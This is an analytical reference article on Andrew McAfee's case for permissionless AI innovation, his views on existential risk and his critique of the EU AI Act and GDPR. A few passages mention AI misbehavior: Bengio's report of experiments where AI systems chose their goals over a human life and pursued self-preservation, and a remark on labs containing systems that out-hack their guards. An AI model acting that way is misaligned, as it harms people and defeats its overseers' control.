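# Andrew McAfee on AI Existential Risk and AI Regulation

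## Permissionless innovation: the rule McAfee proposes

Andrew McAfee is a principal research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, where he studies how digital technology changes companies and economies. He argues that governments should let companies release artificial intelligence (AI) systems and deal with the harms afterwards. His opponents want rules in place first. Some of them worry about everyday harms such as biased decisions, and others about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. McAfee has said far more about regulation than about extinction, so any account of his views has to rely mostly on his rule for regulation.

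McAfee and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote *Race Against the Machine* (2011), *The Second Machine Age* (2014) and *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), in which they argued that digital technology was bringing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. McAfee then wrote *More from Less* (2019), on growth that uses fewer natural resources, and *The Geek Way* (2023), on how Silicon Valley firms manage themselves.

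He also has a commercial interest in AI. McAfee's online biography lists him as a co-founder of Workhelix with Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and James Milin, and *Workhelix*, a page by the investor AI Fund, gives his title as co-chairman. According to a press summary from MIT News, the company breaks jobs into tasks and scores each task for its suitability for AI, so that firms can plan where to adopt the technology. McAfee introduced it to readers of his newsletter in March 2025. A year later, on the podcast *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee* (Lindsey, 2026), he mentioned that the four men had founded an AI company but did not name it. He said he was "talking my own book", trader's slang for promoting what one owns. The remark also concerned Rock's research on which jobs AI affects most, and he did not repeat it when the conversation turned to regulation.

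McAfee also has ties to Google. He was the first visiting fellow in its Technology & Society organization, and the company published his report on the economics of generative AI, which McAfee (2024) summarized in *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*. Light regulation would suit Google and probably Workhelix's customers too. But he was making the same case in 2021, three years before the Google report, and his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

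### How the rule works

McAfee gave his clearest definition of permissionless innovation in 2021, the year the European Union proposed its AI Act. In *We're Not Using Our Best Weapons To Fight Global Warming*, an interview with the European technology conference DLD, he described it as letting people do things first and dealing with the harms "if, and when, they arise". He calls the opposite approach upstream governance, in which regulators try to identify and deal with "all the important possible harms in advance". He acknowledged a spectrum between the two and placed himself "very far over on the permissionless side".

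The term "permissionless innovation" predates McAfee's use of it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer helped popularize it but did not coin it, according to the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle*. The Mercatus Center published his book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, and an expanded edition followed in 2016. Thierer defines the term as a default under which people may experiment with new technologies unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which requires developers to prove first that their invention will not harm anyone, or even any existing norm or tradition.

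Hardly any regulator asks for that much proof. The upstream governance that McAfee argues against is more realistic. It is close to what people usually mean by precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe enough.

Thierer's version shows that the dispute is over the burden of proof. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares the two defaults to a red and a green traffic light, admits that many hybrids lie between them, and asks which light the law should start closer to. The starting point determines what happens when neither side can prove its case, which is most of the time with a new technology. Thierer and his co-authors had already applied the green light to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, partly because they considered the technology to be at a "nascent stage", a reason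 that weakens as it matures.

McAfee presented his own version at the 2023 Web Summit in Lisbon, in a talk titled *How do we regulate AI?*. *Insights Into the State of AI From Web Summit 2023*, by the software company Luware, paraphrases the talk. His example was the smartphone. Manufacturers released it without asking anyone whether a camera in every pocket was acceptable, and some people used it to take invasive photographs. American laws against peeping toms did not explicitly forbid this, but legislators closed the gap within two days of the incidents coming to light.

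Under this rule, companies release a product first, and any visible harm is then corrected under existing law where possible. Legislators pass a new statute, aimed at the specific abuse, only if existing law has a gap. Nobody bans the phone or requires its maker to get a license. According to Luware, McAfee insisted that this is still regulation and that he differs from his opponents about its timing.

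McAfee's story closely resembles Commonwealth v. Robertson. In March 2014, the highest court of Massachusetts ruled in that case that the state's peeping-tom law did not cover a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on Boston's trolleys. The police had arrested him in August 2010. If this is the case McAfee had in mind, Massachusetts corrected its law two days after the ruling but more than three years after the harm.

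### Why he prefers to wait

McAfee's main reason is that he doubts people's foresight. He told DLD that he was not confident any group of people could do upstream governance well. The history of AI gives him some support. He told Lindsey that he asks leading AI researchers whether they had expected large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do what they now do, and that every one has said no. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock treat Thierer's approach as only one of the options open to governments, but they also think that regulating AI well will be unusually hard. They cite solar power, where forecasters kept predicting a slowdown for over a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

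This shows that regulators will often guess wrong, but not that waiting to regulate is safe. The rule works only if the harms are small enough to repair afterwards, and if nobody can foresee what harms a technology will do, nobody can foresee that they will be that small.

McAfee told DLD that whenever he sees the phrase "AI", he mentally substitutes the word "spreadsheet", an analogy meant to lower the stakes. A complicated spreadsheet is powerful, widely used and opaque, but nobody has to satisfy a list of requirements before releasing one. The analogy is a decent reply to people who object to AI merely because it is opaque, but it no longer describes the technology well. By March 2026 McAfee was telling Lindsey that "we are in uncharted territory", and recounting how the head of the AI company Anthropic had confirmed to him that its model Claude had basically written one of the company's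 own products.

A second reason is that the good uses come from many entrepreneurs trying things, and every requirement before release reduces their number. In a *Financial Times* article that MIT News excerpted, McAfee objected to "restricting the field of potential innovators to those who can afford high upfront costs". He likes Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which growth comes from new firms and methods that displace old ones, and he adds that the destruction is always easier to predict than the creation. An official who weighs expected harms against expected benefits will therefore tend to see the harms and miss the benefits.

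McAfee also made a harsher charge, telling Lindsey that upstream governance is "an incumbent protection strategy". His example was American retail banking. He does not expect four 23-year-olds with an AI coding tool to take market share from the big banks, because a new bank has to ask so many people for permission. He contrasted banking with rocketry, where SpaceX has embarrassed every established company.

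The contrast is weaker than he makes it. By his own account, SpaceX is the only organization NASA has certified to carry American astronauts from American soil. Boeing, the incumbent, expected the same certification in 2024, but after reviewing data from its test flight, NASA refused to let the crew return in its capsule. NASA was acting more as a customer than as a regulator, but its demanding advance check still let the newcomer prove itself and exposed problems at the established firm. Whether approval protects incumbents seems to depend on whether it tests the product or mostly takes up lawyers' time, so the charge has to be shown for each rule.

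The last reason is that a system in which people can correct mistakes is better than one that makes mistakes impossible. According to Luware, McAfee made this argument at Web Summit, borrowing it from Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia. Wikipedia lets strangers edit its pages without approval, and it works far better than most people would have guessed. Wales explained part of the reason in a 2007 interview, the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Building Community Knowledge*. Editing an article creates a new version and keeps the old one, so vandalism takes almost no effort to undo.

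The Wales principle is persuasive only where someone can easily restore the earlier state, as with a faulty app or a bad recommendation system. It gives no guidance about harm that cannot be undone.

### Concessions and exceptions

McAfee told DLD that under his rule "there will be harms, and governments will be slow to catch up." But he doubts that upstream governance would avoid all those harms or make governments any faster. He also doesn't want technology left without any law. In *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It*, McAfee (2024) wrote that a sector as large as tech is "going to need oversight and governance". A few paragraphs earlier, he had urged the EU to adopt a "hands-off, laissez-faire attitude toward tech regulation". The two statements are consistent only if he mostly means oversight that follows a harm.

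McAfee does accept rules in advance in some areas. In the DLD interview he named new drugs, and factories that would otherwise pollute until they were told to stop. He may also accept such rules for some uses of AI. Luware reports that at Web Summit he supported upstream governance for high-risk systems and permissionless innovation everywhere else, although the company's blog was paraphrasing him and may have smoothed his wording. If the paraphrase is accurate, his disagreement with the EU is largely about which uses count as high-risk. In 2021 he complained that the draft law would put an app that tests people's English in that category.

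McAfee wants governments to do more about climate change. He called a carbon price one of the two best weapons against global warming (the other is nuclear power) and complained that most of the world was not using it. This largely fits his support for permissionless innovation and his distrust of official foresight. The government charges for each ton emitted, and firms decide how to emit less without asking permission. Officials have to estimate the damage per ton, but they don't have to predict which technologies will succeed. But AI has no obvious equivalent of the ton, a measurable unit of harm on which to set a price, and McAfee did not propose one in the interview.

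McAfee did not state a principle that separates drugs and smoke from most AI. Thierer separates them by the seriousness of the harm, and in an interview with the Manhattan Institute he gave a new drug as his example. That test is reasonable, but it applies to uses rather than technologies, so an AI system that sets drug doses would be treated like the drugs. The wording of the test also matters. In R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer's threshold is a "concrete, near-term threat", which would exclude any danger that is distant or hard to specify, however large.

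The ability to foresee harm could justify regulating pollution early, but not drugs. Regulators can act early on factory smoke because everyone knows what it does. Nobody can say in advance what a new compound will do to patients, which is the whole reason trials come before sale. If McAfee's doubt about foresight were decisive, drug approval would be hopeless, yet he supports it. Some of his allies are more consistent. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* attacks the rule that dying cancer patients must wait for official permission to try new drugs.

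Drug regulators don't have to predict a drug's effects because they require tests. McAfee's exceptions probably best fit something like a rule that requires approval when the possible harm is grave and hard to reverse, and a test before release has a fair chance of catching it. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to test for, so a test is less likely to catch the harm. This gives McAfee a real reason to treat it differently from a drug, though that reason weakens as testing improves.

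### Waiting as a choice

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich object to the idea that governments can wait until the facts are known. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), they criticize "Silicon Valley libertarians" in general and do not mention McAfee. "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision," they write, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. This comparison poses a problem for McAfee, who exempts pollution from his rule for much the same reason.

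They share his doubts about foresight. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But unlike him, they conclude that a government need not choose between bad rules now and no rules until later, because it can pass a tentative rule, watch what happens and revise it. In effect, this applies the Wales principle to legislation by letting regulators make mistakes too and making those mistakes easy to correct.

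McAfee can draw most of a good reply from what Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede. They accept that agreement on rules is hard to reach, that institutions prefer stability to revision, and that rules tend to persist even when there is evidence against them. A company can patch a product in an afternoon, but a parliament may need years to repeal a mistake, and by then firms have built compliance departments around it. If errors in law last longer than errors in products, it makes sense to risk the product errors first. McAfee can also grant that waiting is a decision, since he has only ever claimed that it gives better outcomes.

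But McAfee's own rule also depends on the legislature. When existing law leaves a gap, legislators have to pass a specific statute to close it. If they are too slow to repeal bad rules, they will often be too slow to pass that statute, and the harm will continue while they deliberate. McAfee's reply therefore works best for harms that companies, customers or courts can correct without new legislation, and worst for those that only a new law can stop.

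## What McAfee has said about AI catastrophe

McAfee has said little about whether AI could destroy humanity. He took part in some of the early public discussions of the question, and in 2015 and again around 2023 he said he was not worried. He gave his reasons briefly, and the most specific one no longer holds.

### The record from 2014 to 2023

McAfee spoke on a panel at MIT on May 24, 2014, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, that launched the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed McAfee's subject as the "second machine age, economic bounty and disparity". The subject of another panelist, the physicist Frank Wilczek, was near-term AI and autonomous weapons. McAfee was there as an economic thinker, so his presence is little evidence of his view of extinction.

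In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The attendee booklet, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), includes McAfee along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.)

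Two open letters came from this circle. The first was Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its prominent signatories include Brynjolfsson but not McAfee, who could still be among the more than 11,000 other people who signed. Even if he did sign, that would not prove much, because the signatories asked for research on making AI do what people want and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction.

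McAfee certainly signed the second one, MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*, in June 2015. The Future of Life Institute said its own conference and letter had inspired it. But the *Open Letter* is about stagnant household incomes and the shrinking share of national income paid in wages, and does not mention catastrophe.

McAfee made his fullest statement on the subject in February 2015, on a panel with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans and Robots in the Economy* (2015), he expected recent advances to matter a great deal economically but agreed with Brooks that they would not be "existentially significant on any timeframe that we really need to worry about". As he understood it, AI researchers faced ten to twenty fundamental problems, including common sense, and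 the breakthroughs showed real progress on only one, learning in an unstructured environment. He doubted the timetable for machine minds but did not think them impossible in principle.

An audience member then asked why anyone should trust the panel over Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Brooks answered that people had been predicting human-level AI in fifteen to twenty years for sixty years. He added that the fear of a runaway AI assumes the system would rewrite itself, and that no existing system could write even a ten-line program.

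McAfee presented some of the opposing arguments. He had attended a conference that January, almost certainly the one in Puerto Rico, where specialists gave dates around 2035 or 2040. They thought that computing power and better maps of the brain would solve the remaining problems. He also pointed to a program from London that had learned to play old Atari games without being told the rules. Both times he ended by siding with Brooks.

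He was more direct in a Bloomberg interview from when *The Geek Way* was new, probably around 2023. "I personally am not worried about the existential, the alignment risks of AI," he said, in an excerpt published by MIT News. Alignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. McAfee reasoned that all very powerful tools bring harm and require vigilance, and he did not see AI as a big exception. He said people should "be vigilant and stop the bad uses".

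Stopping bad uses addresses a different danger from the one McAfee had just named. It works against a criminal or terrorist with a powerful tool, a problem he had taken seriously in 2015, when he told the same Council on Foreign Relations audience that "the bad guys" would use these technologies too. In the alignment case, the people running the system may have good intentions and still lose control of it. To answer that worry, McAfee would have to explain why AI will remain a tool, but in the excerpt he assumes that it will.

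The big public argument about AI in 2023 was over an open letter calling for a pause. Its organizers wanted developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months while other AI research continued, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). McAfee does not seem to have taken a prominent position on the letter. His remarks to Bloomberg suggest that he would have seen no need for a pause, but that is an inference.

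### The March 2026 interview

By March 2026 Brooks's ten-line program was out of date, as McAfee acknowledged. He told Lindsey that Brooks had long pointed out how bad computers were at writing code, but "now they're not."

Lindsey then raised recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one, and called it a "nirvana". McAfee replied "And I love it", but immediately added that people on his social media feed now shorten it to RSI, so he may have meant the prospect or only the abbreviation. McAfee was clearly excited, though. He said his contacts in Silicon Valley were telling him that self-improvement had already begun and was "not hypothetical anymore". He also said that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, had trained a weather forecasting system over a weekend and then asked it to suggest improvements to itself, which it did.

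In 2015 McAfee sided with a man who dismissed the danger partly because machines could not program. In 2026 McAfee was happily describing machines that program very well, so one of the main reasons for calm no longer held, but he did not revisit the conclusion it had supported. This does not show that the danger is real, since a system can write excellent code without having any goals of its own. Extinction did not come up, and Lindsey asked about jobs when he turned to the "darker side" of the technology.

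McAfee said he doesn't "have an informed perspective" on whether large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially anything a person can. He said he listens carefully to two eminent AI researchers who doubt it, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. As he explained their view, a language model represents language but has no model of the physical world, where dropped objects fall, so it will need to be combined with or replaced by something that has one.

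This is not much reason for comfort. LeCun and Li doubt one route to general intelligence, and both have founded companies to try another. McAfee said he was excited about those companies and wanted "more shots on goal". If LeCun and Li are right, general intelligence may take longer to arrive, but it will not necessarily be safer.

### Nuclear power and the trouble with intuition

McAfee has another argument that his readers could easily apply to AI. In the 2021 interview with DLD, he said his intuition is that nuclear power is "scary and bad". He was a child when the Three Mile Island accident happened and in college when Chernobyl exploded. But he said that even counting those events, the evidence is overwhelming that nuclear is just about the safest power there is. He said something similar about genetically modified crops, which many people see as a violation of nature even though they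 are safe as far as anyone knows. He advised people to stop listening to their intuition.

He did not draw the parallel with AI himself, although earlier in the interview he had questioned whether AI was "so powerful and so scary" that an English test built on it needed heavy regulation. The parallel works well for the English test because schools have long tested people's English, and the ways a test can go wrong are familiar.

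This argument works much less well for superintelligence. McAfee can overrule his intuition about reactors because engineers have run them for decades and researchers have compared the deaths they cause with those from coal. Nobody has decades of experience with AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Without that record, the argument shows only that frightened people are sometimes wrong, which is also true of people who aren't worried.

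Even a long record without accidents would be weaker evidence of safety for AI than it is for reactors. Accident statistics work well for harms that happen often enough to count. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it, so people would probably see twenty years without a catastrophe whether the annual risk was zero or one in a thousand.

The nuclear safety record also comes from an industry that needs a license before it can operate a reactor, so it reflects regulation as well as the technology. That makes it an awkward example for McAfee, who wants technology released without permission. He still has a good point that fear of a technology can also harm people. Countries that turned away from nuclear power often burned coal instead, and coal has killed far more people. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it could also lead to deaths.

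### Harms that nobody can correct

Under permissionless innovation, people deal with harms after they occur, so they must survive and keep enough control over events to respond. This approach can work even after a great deal of damage, but not after extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Its defenders can reply that small disasters will come before big ones. Brooks made this argument on the 2015 Council on Foreign Relations panel, saying that before there is an AI that could take over the world, there will be "really annoying AIs", and people will get annoyed and stop them. This is plausible for many kinds of failure, but it depends on the early failures being visible and on people still being able to switch the system off when they want to.

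A made-up example, this reference's own, shows how much turns on recovery. Suppose that rules made in advance are worth having when

p × e × (1 − r) × L > C

Here p is the chance of the harm, L is its size, e is the share of it that the rules would prevent, and r is the share that people could recover afterwards. C is the cost of the rules, including the good products that never appear because of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000, and rules that cost 2 would prevent half of it. If people can recover 90% of the damage later, the left side is 0.5, so the rules aren't worth their cost. They are worth it if people can recover nothing, because the left side is then 5. The rules break even when people can recover 60% of the damage.

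McAfee's case for waiting is therefore good when r is high, as it is for most software. When r is zero, the case holds only if one of the other numbers favors waiting. His doubt about regulators' foresight amounts to a claim that e is low. This has some force, because in the example, rules that prevented less than a fifth of an unrecoverable harm would still cost more than they saved. His lack of worry presumably means that he thinks p is low, though he did not give Bloomberg a number. The break-even value of p is 0.4%.

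Both ways to avoid this conclusion apply in fewer cases as L, the loss assigned to extinction, grows. If L is a million instead of a thousand, the same rules become worthwhile at a risk of one in 250,000.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, reasons in roughly the same way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that some catastrophes, including extinction and the destruction of democracy, are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". He fears machines much smarter than people that have "their own preservation goals" and so compete with humanity. He cites experiments in which AI systems, forced to choose between their goals and a human life, sometimes chose their goals. He expects major risks within five to ten years, possibly sooner, and wants independent outsiders to examine how AI companies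 handle safety.

Bengio's 1% is a good reason to look hard for a measure that would help, but it doesn't show which measure would. A rule that prevents no harm has no benefit however large L is, and a bad rule could even raise p. Winter and Bullock, who share much of Bengio's concern, warn that strict regulation could push AI development into countries with less oversight. They also complain that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

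Winter and Bullock also object to leaving AI safety to the market. AI companies have reasons to avoid a disaster, but they are also under pressure to move fast, and the gravest risks fall largely on people who are not their customers. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating much. They would have governments write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, protect employees who raise the alarm, and require AI companies to report on their most advanced models. They argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

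McAfee could accept a good deal of this. His rule relies on governments noticing a harm and responding to it, and he admits they will be slow, so he has good reason to want them faster. Winter and Bullock also say their measures would put only negligible burdens on companies. That is believable for whistleblower protection, but less so for mandatory government testing before release, which is also on their list and looks a lot like the upstream governance McAfee dislikes.

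### The case for treating AI as normal

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest defense of a position near McAfee's. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They argue that inventing a capability is quick, but organizations take years to work out how to use it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. McAfee sees the same slowness in the executives he teaches. He told Lindsey that change in big, old companies "ain't going to be quick", for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology.

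Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness does much to keep people safe, because a company will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. A system with bad goals should therefore fail early, where it can do only limited damage. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because society would then depend on those few. They would focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm from any source and recover from it. In the terms of the example, they think r is already fairly high and want to raise it.

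This gives McAfee the argument missing from his remarks to Bloomberg, but he may not like what it requires. Resilience takes preparation, and governments would have to do much of it before the harm occurs. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to Winter and Bullock's than to a hands-off policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weakest when applied to AI companies. A bank may take ten years to trust a new model, but the company that built it can use it to develop the next one the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a clever system in a laboratory has little power over the world until people give it some. Whether that answer is enough depends on how well the laboratory can contain a system that is better at finding security holes than the people guarding it.

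## McAfee's case against European AI rules

The European Union's AI Act deals mostly with harms more ordinary than extinction, such as an unfair exam grade or a rejected loan application. McAfee began criticizing it in 2021, when the European Commission published its draft, with the *Financial Times* article about high upfront costs. In the passage that MIT News excerpted, he added that shutting out poorer innovators is also risky, because it slows growth and leaves a region with fewer successful companies.

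### Duolingo and the spreadsheet

McAfee's main example that summer was the language-learning app Duolingo. In a talk at the DLD conference, he said even Duolingo could count as a high-risk system under the draft because it uses sophisticated algorithms to evaluate its users.

McAfee was probably right about Duolingo's English test but not about its lessons. The draft covered AI intended to assess students in educational institutions or people taking tests commonly required for admission to them. Many universities accept Duolingo's test from foreign applicants, so it plausibly fell under the draft. Its vocabulary app did not, unless a school used it to grade students.

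The adopted law lists four high-risk educational uses: deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education suits them, and monitoring tests for cheating. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put a language-learning app outside the high-risk category, as long as students choose to use it and it does not lead to a recognized credential. The English test is harder to classify, because a product can count as high-risk if it leads to a certificate that public authorities recognize. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

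The case for treating the test as high-risk is reasonable. An applicant can lose a university place because of a wrong score, and neither the applicant nor the university may ever discover the error. McAfee's rule relies on people noticing a harm and correcting it, so it works poorly for errors like this.

McAfee's test of replacing the word "AI" with "spreadsheet" gives a mixed result here. The AI Act would not normally apply if a university used a spreadsheet formula to reject applicants, but it would if the university used a trained model. McAfee can fairly ask why. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. McAfee says complicated spreadsheets are opaque too. But an expert with the file can trace a spreadsheet's result back through its formulas, and nobody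 can yet do that reliably for a large neural network. The draft guidelines also exempt an AI tool that only calculates a student's average grade, a task much like what a spreadsheet does.

### What the Act requires, and when

A high-risk classification is not a ban. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the provider has to:

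- run risk-management and quality-management systems
- control the quality of its training data
- keep detailed technical documentation
- give instructions to the organizations that use the system
- register it in a public EU database
- monitor it after release

Providers of educational AI systems check their own compliance, so they do not need a license from a regulator. But they have to do most of this work before the first sale, and much of it costs about the same for a thousand users as for ten million. McAfee objected to this kind of upfront cost.

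A provider can avoid these duties if its system does only something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human decision, and does not profile people. Working out who qualifies is itself a burden. The draft guidelines contain over 130 pages of examples, and if a company's general-purpose product does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, those uses may count as part of the product's purpose.

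Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest followed in August 2026. The main high-risk duties were due then too, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the deadline. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and cars. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026.

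The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026. This supports McAfee's doubts about upstream governance, since legislators set duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them. But the delay also shows that legislators can revise a rule before it does much damage.

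McAfee told Lindsey in March 2026 that European companies were petitioning for a pause or a rollback, and that he did not see the willpower to change things. The companies later got the pause, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who also thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) writes that Brussels has only gained time.

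### From compliance costs to missing companies

McAfee argues more broadly that rules like these explain part of Europe's weakness in technology. Compliance costs money before a product earns any, so fewer new companies enter the market and established ones face less competition. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies hoping that a few will become huge, put their money elsewhere. After some decades, the region has few large young companies.

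His example of American retail banking illustrates the middle of this chain: the need for so many permissions keeps Silicon Valley's investors away. He told Lindsey that he wishes Patrick Collison's company Stripe would run America's dominant retail bank in five years, but doesn't expect it to. This account of banking is plausible, but a new bank needs official approval before it can take deposits, and the AI Act requires much less than that of most companies. The example therefore shows what very heavy regulation can do, but is little evidence about the effects of lighter rules.

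The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, is a closer comparison. In *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It*, McAfee cites Thierer's summary of research on the law. Thierer lists less entrepreneurship and venture capital, worse financial results for companies that target European customers, and a larger market share for the big American companies, which could afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply.

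McAfee also quotes a study of Android apps. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They then built a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and compared the long run with and without GDPR. In the model, the law reduces both app use and consumer surplus by about a third. (Consumer surplus is the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.)

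This is good evidence that a privacy law can discourage small developers. The drop in new apps is probably the more worrying finding, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and fewer new apps will tend to mean fewer successful ones. The estimated losses of a third are less certain than the app counts because they depend on the model's assumptions.

The economists also did not put a value on privacy. They wrote that GDPR has substantial costs "whatever the privacy benefits", which leaves open whether the law was worth it. McAfee went further with Lindsey, calling the research "overwhelming" and the benefits "nebulous" and "feel-good". The benefits are hard to measure, but they may still be large.

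The AI Act may also do less damage than GDPR. GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data, so even the maker of a simple game may have to comply. The AI Act's heavier duties apply only to certain uses. Those duties could discourage startups that make hiring or grading software, but a similar fall in the number of AI products overall seems unlikely.

### The quarrel with Draghi

McAfee takes much of his evidence for the later part of the chain from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi reported that venture capital funding in the EU was around 80% lower than in the United States at every stage. He also found that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been founded from scratch, rather than through a merger or spin-off, in the previous fifty years, while all six American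 companies worth more than €1 trillion had.

McAfee then lowered the threshold to $10 billion and counted again. In March 2026 he told Lindsey that the EU had around 20 public from-scratch companies of that size, together worth about $0.5 trillion. The American ones were worth $35 trillion, or 70 times as much.

The exact ratio depends on which companies he counts. He leaves out ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced computer chips, because it came out of the electronics company Philips. The German software company SAP, founded in 1972, is slightly too old. Apple turned fifty less than a week after the interview came out. Adding or removing companies like these would change both totals considerably, but the United States would still be far ahead.

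McAfee admires Draghi's diagnosis, but not what he takes to be the report's central recommendation for technology, which is more and better-directed public spending on research. He points out in *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It* that European governments already spend a larger share of GDP on research than the American government does, and that their total spending is within 20% of the American total.

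McAfee compares the EU to a farmer who gets a fifth of his neighbor's yield. The farmer already uses slightly more water per hectare than she does, but he decides to switch to her irrigation system because it is different from his. McAfee says a good neighbor would tell him that this probably won't help much, because the two farms already use similar amounts of water, and that he should look at what they do most differently. In the EU's case, McAfee thinks that difference is regulation, so he wants the EU to take a laissez-faire attitude toward the technology sector.

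Draghi also criticized burdensome regulation in his report, so he and McAfee disagree mainly about priorities. The farm story is a good argument against expecting much from research spending, but it does not show that regulation is the problem. The farms could also differ in soil or seed, as McAfee admits. "Is this the biggest difference? I don't know how to answer that question," he writes about regulation. He mentions the stigma of business failure in Europe and America's more flexible labor force, and says only that the regulatory differences "feel larger" to him. He was also cautious in 2021, when he told DLD that Europe's lag was puzzling given its wealth, schools and institutions, and that its approach to regulating AI was "only part of the reason".

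### The gap is older than the rules

The dates are a problem for McAfee's argument. Nvidia was founded in 1993, Amazon in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. GDPR did not apply until 2018, so it cannot explain why Europe failed to produce its own versions of these companies. The AI Act explains even less of the gap, because its rules for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

Stock market values point the same way. Becker, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *The Value Gap*, compared listed companies in the United States with those in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland. American companies were worth about a third more in total in 2008 and over 300% more by 2023, a difference of $34 trillion. The gap started to widen sharply after 2014, four years before GDPR applied. (This figure covers listed companies of every age, so its closeness to McAfee's $35 trillion is a coincidence.)

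McAfee could reply that Europe regulated heavily long before GDPR. He calls the contrast between laissez-faire America and state-directed Europe an old cliché but a valid one, and the EU had a data protection law by 1995. He may be right, but he would need evidence about the older rules, and the Android study covers only GDPR. He could more easily defend the modest claim that the new laws make the gap harder to close, even though they did not create it. The Android study gives that claim some support.

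### Markets, money and bankruptcy

The legal scholar Anu Bradford thinks the gap has other causes. A European company that wants to grow has to deal with many languages and national laws. Amazon could start by selling English-language books to one enormous market, which no European bookseller could do. European startups can often raise their first money at home but struggle to raise the larger sums they need later, partly because American pension funds and universities have been freer to invest in risky companies. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure expensive. Stricter labor laws make it harder to dismiss people, so startups are more cautious about offering generous pay and stock options.

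Bradford's remaining factor is immigration. She cites a finding that 55% of America's billion-dollar companies have an immigrant founder. Stripe, McAfee's top pick to disrupt banking, is a good example, since Patrick Collison and his brother grew up in Ireland and built the company in California.

Becker and colleagues provide numbers for two of these explanations, market size and money. When a European country's economy grows by 1%, the sales of companies based there rise by about 0.8%. They found no such link between American companies and their home states, which suggests that American companies sell to the whole country while many European ones still depend on their home market. Venture capital investment reached 0.5% of GDP in the United States in 2023, compared with 0.15% in Denmark, the most active European country. Most of the growth in that gap since 2008 came from late-stage funding,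 which helps promising companies become large ones.

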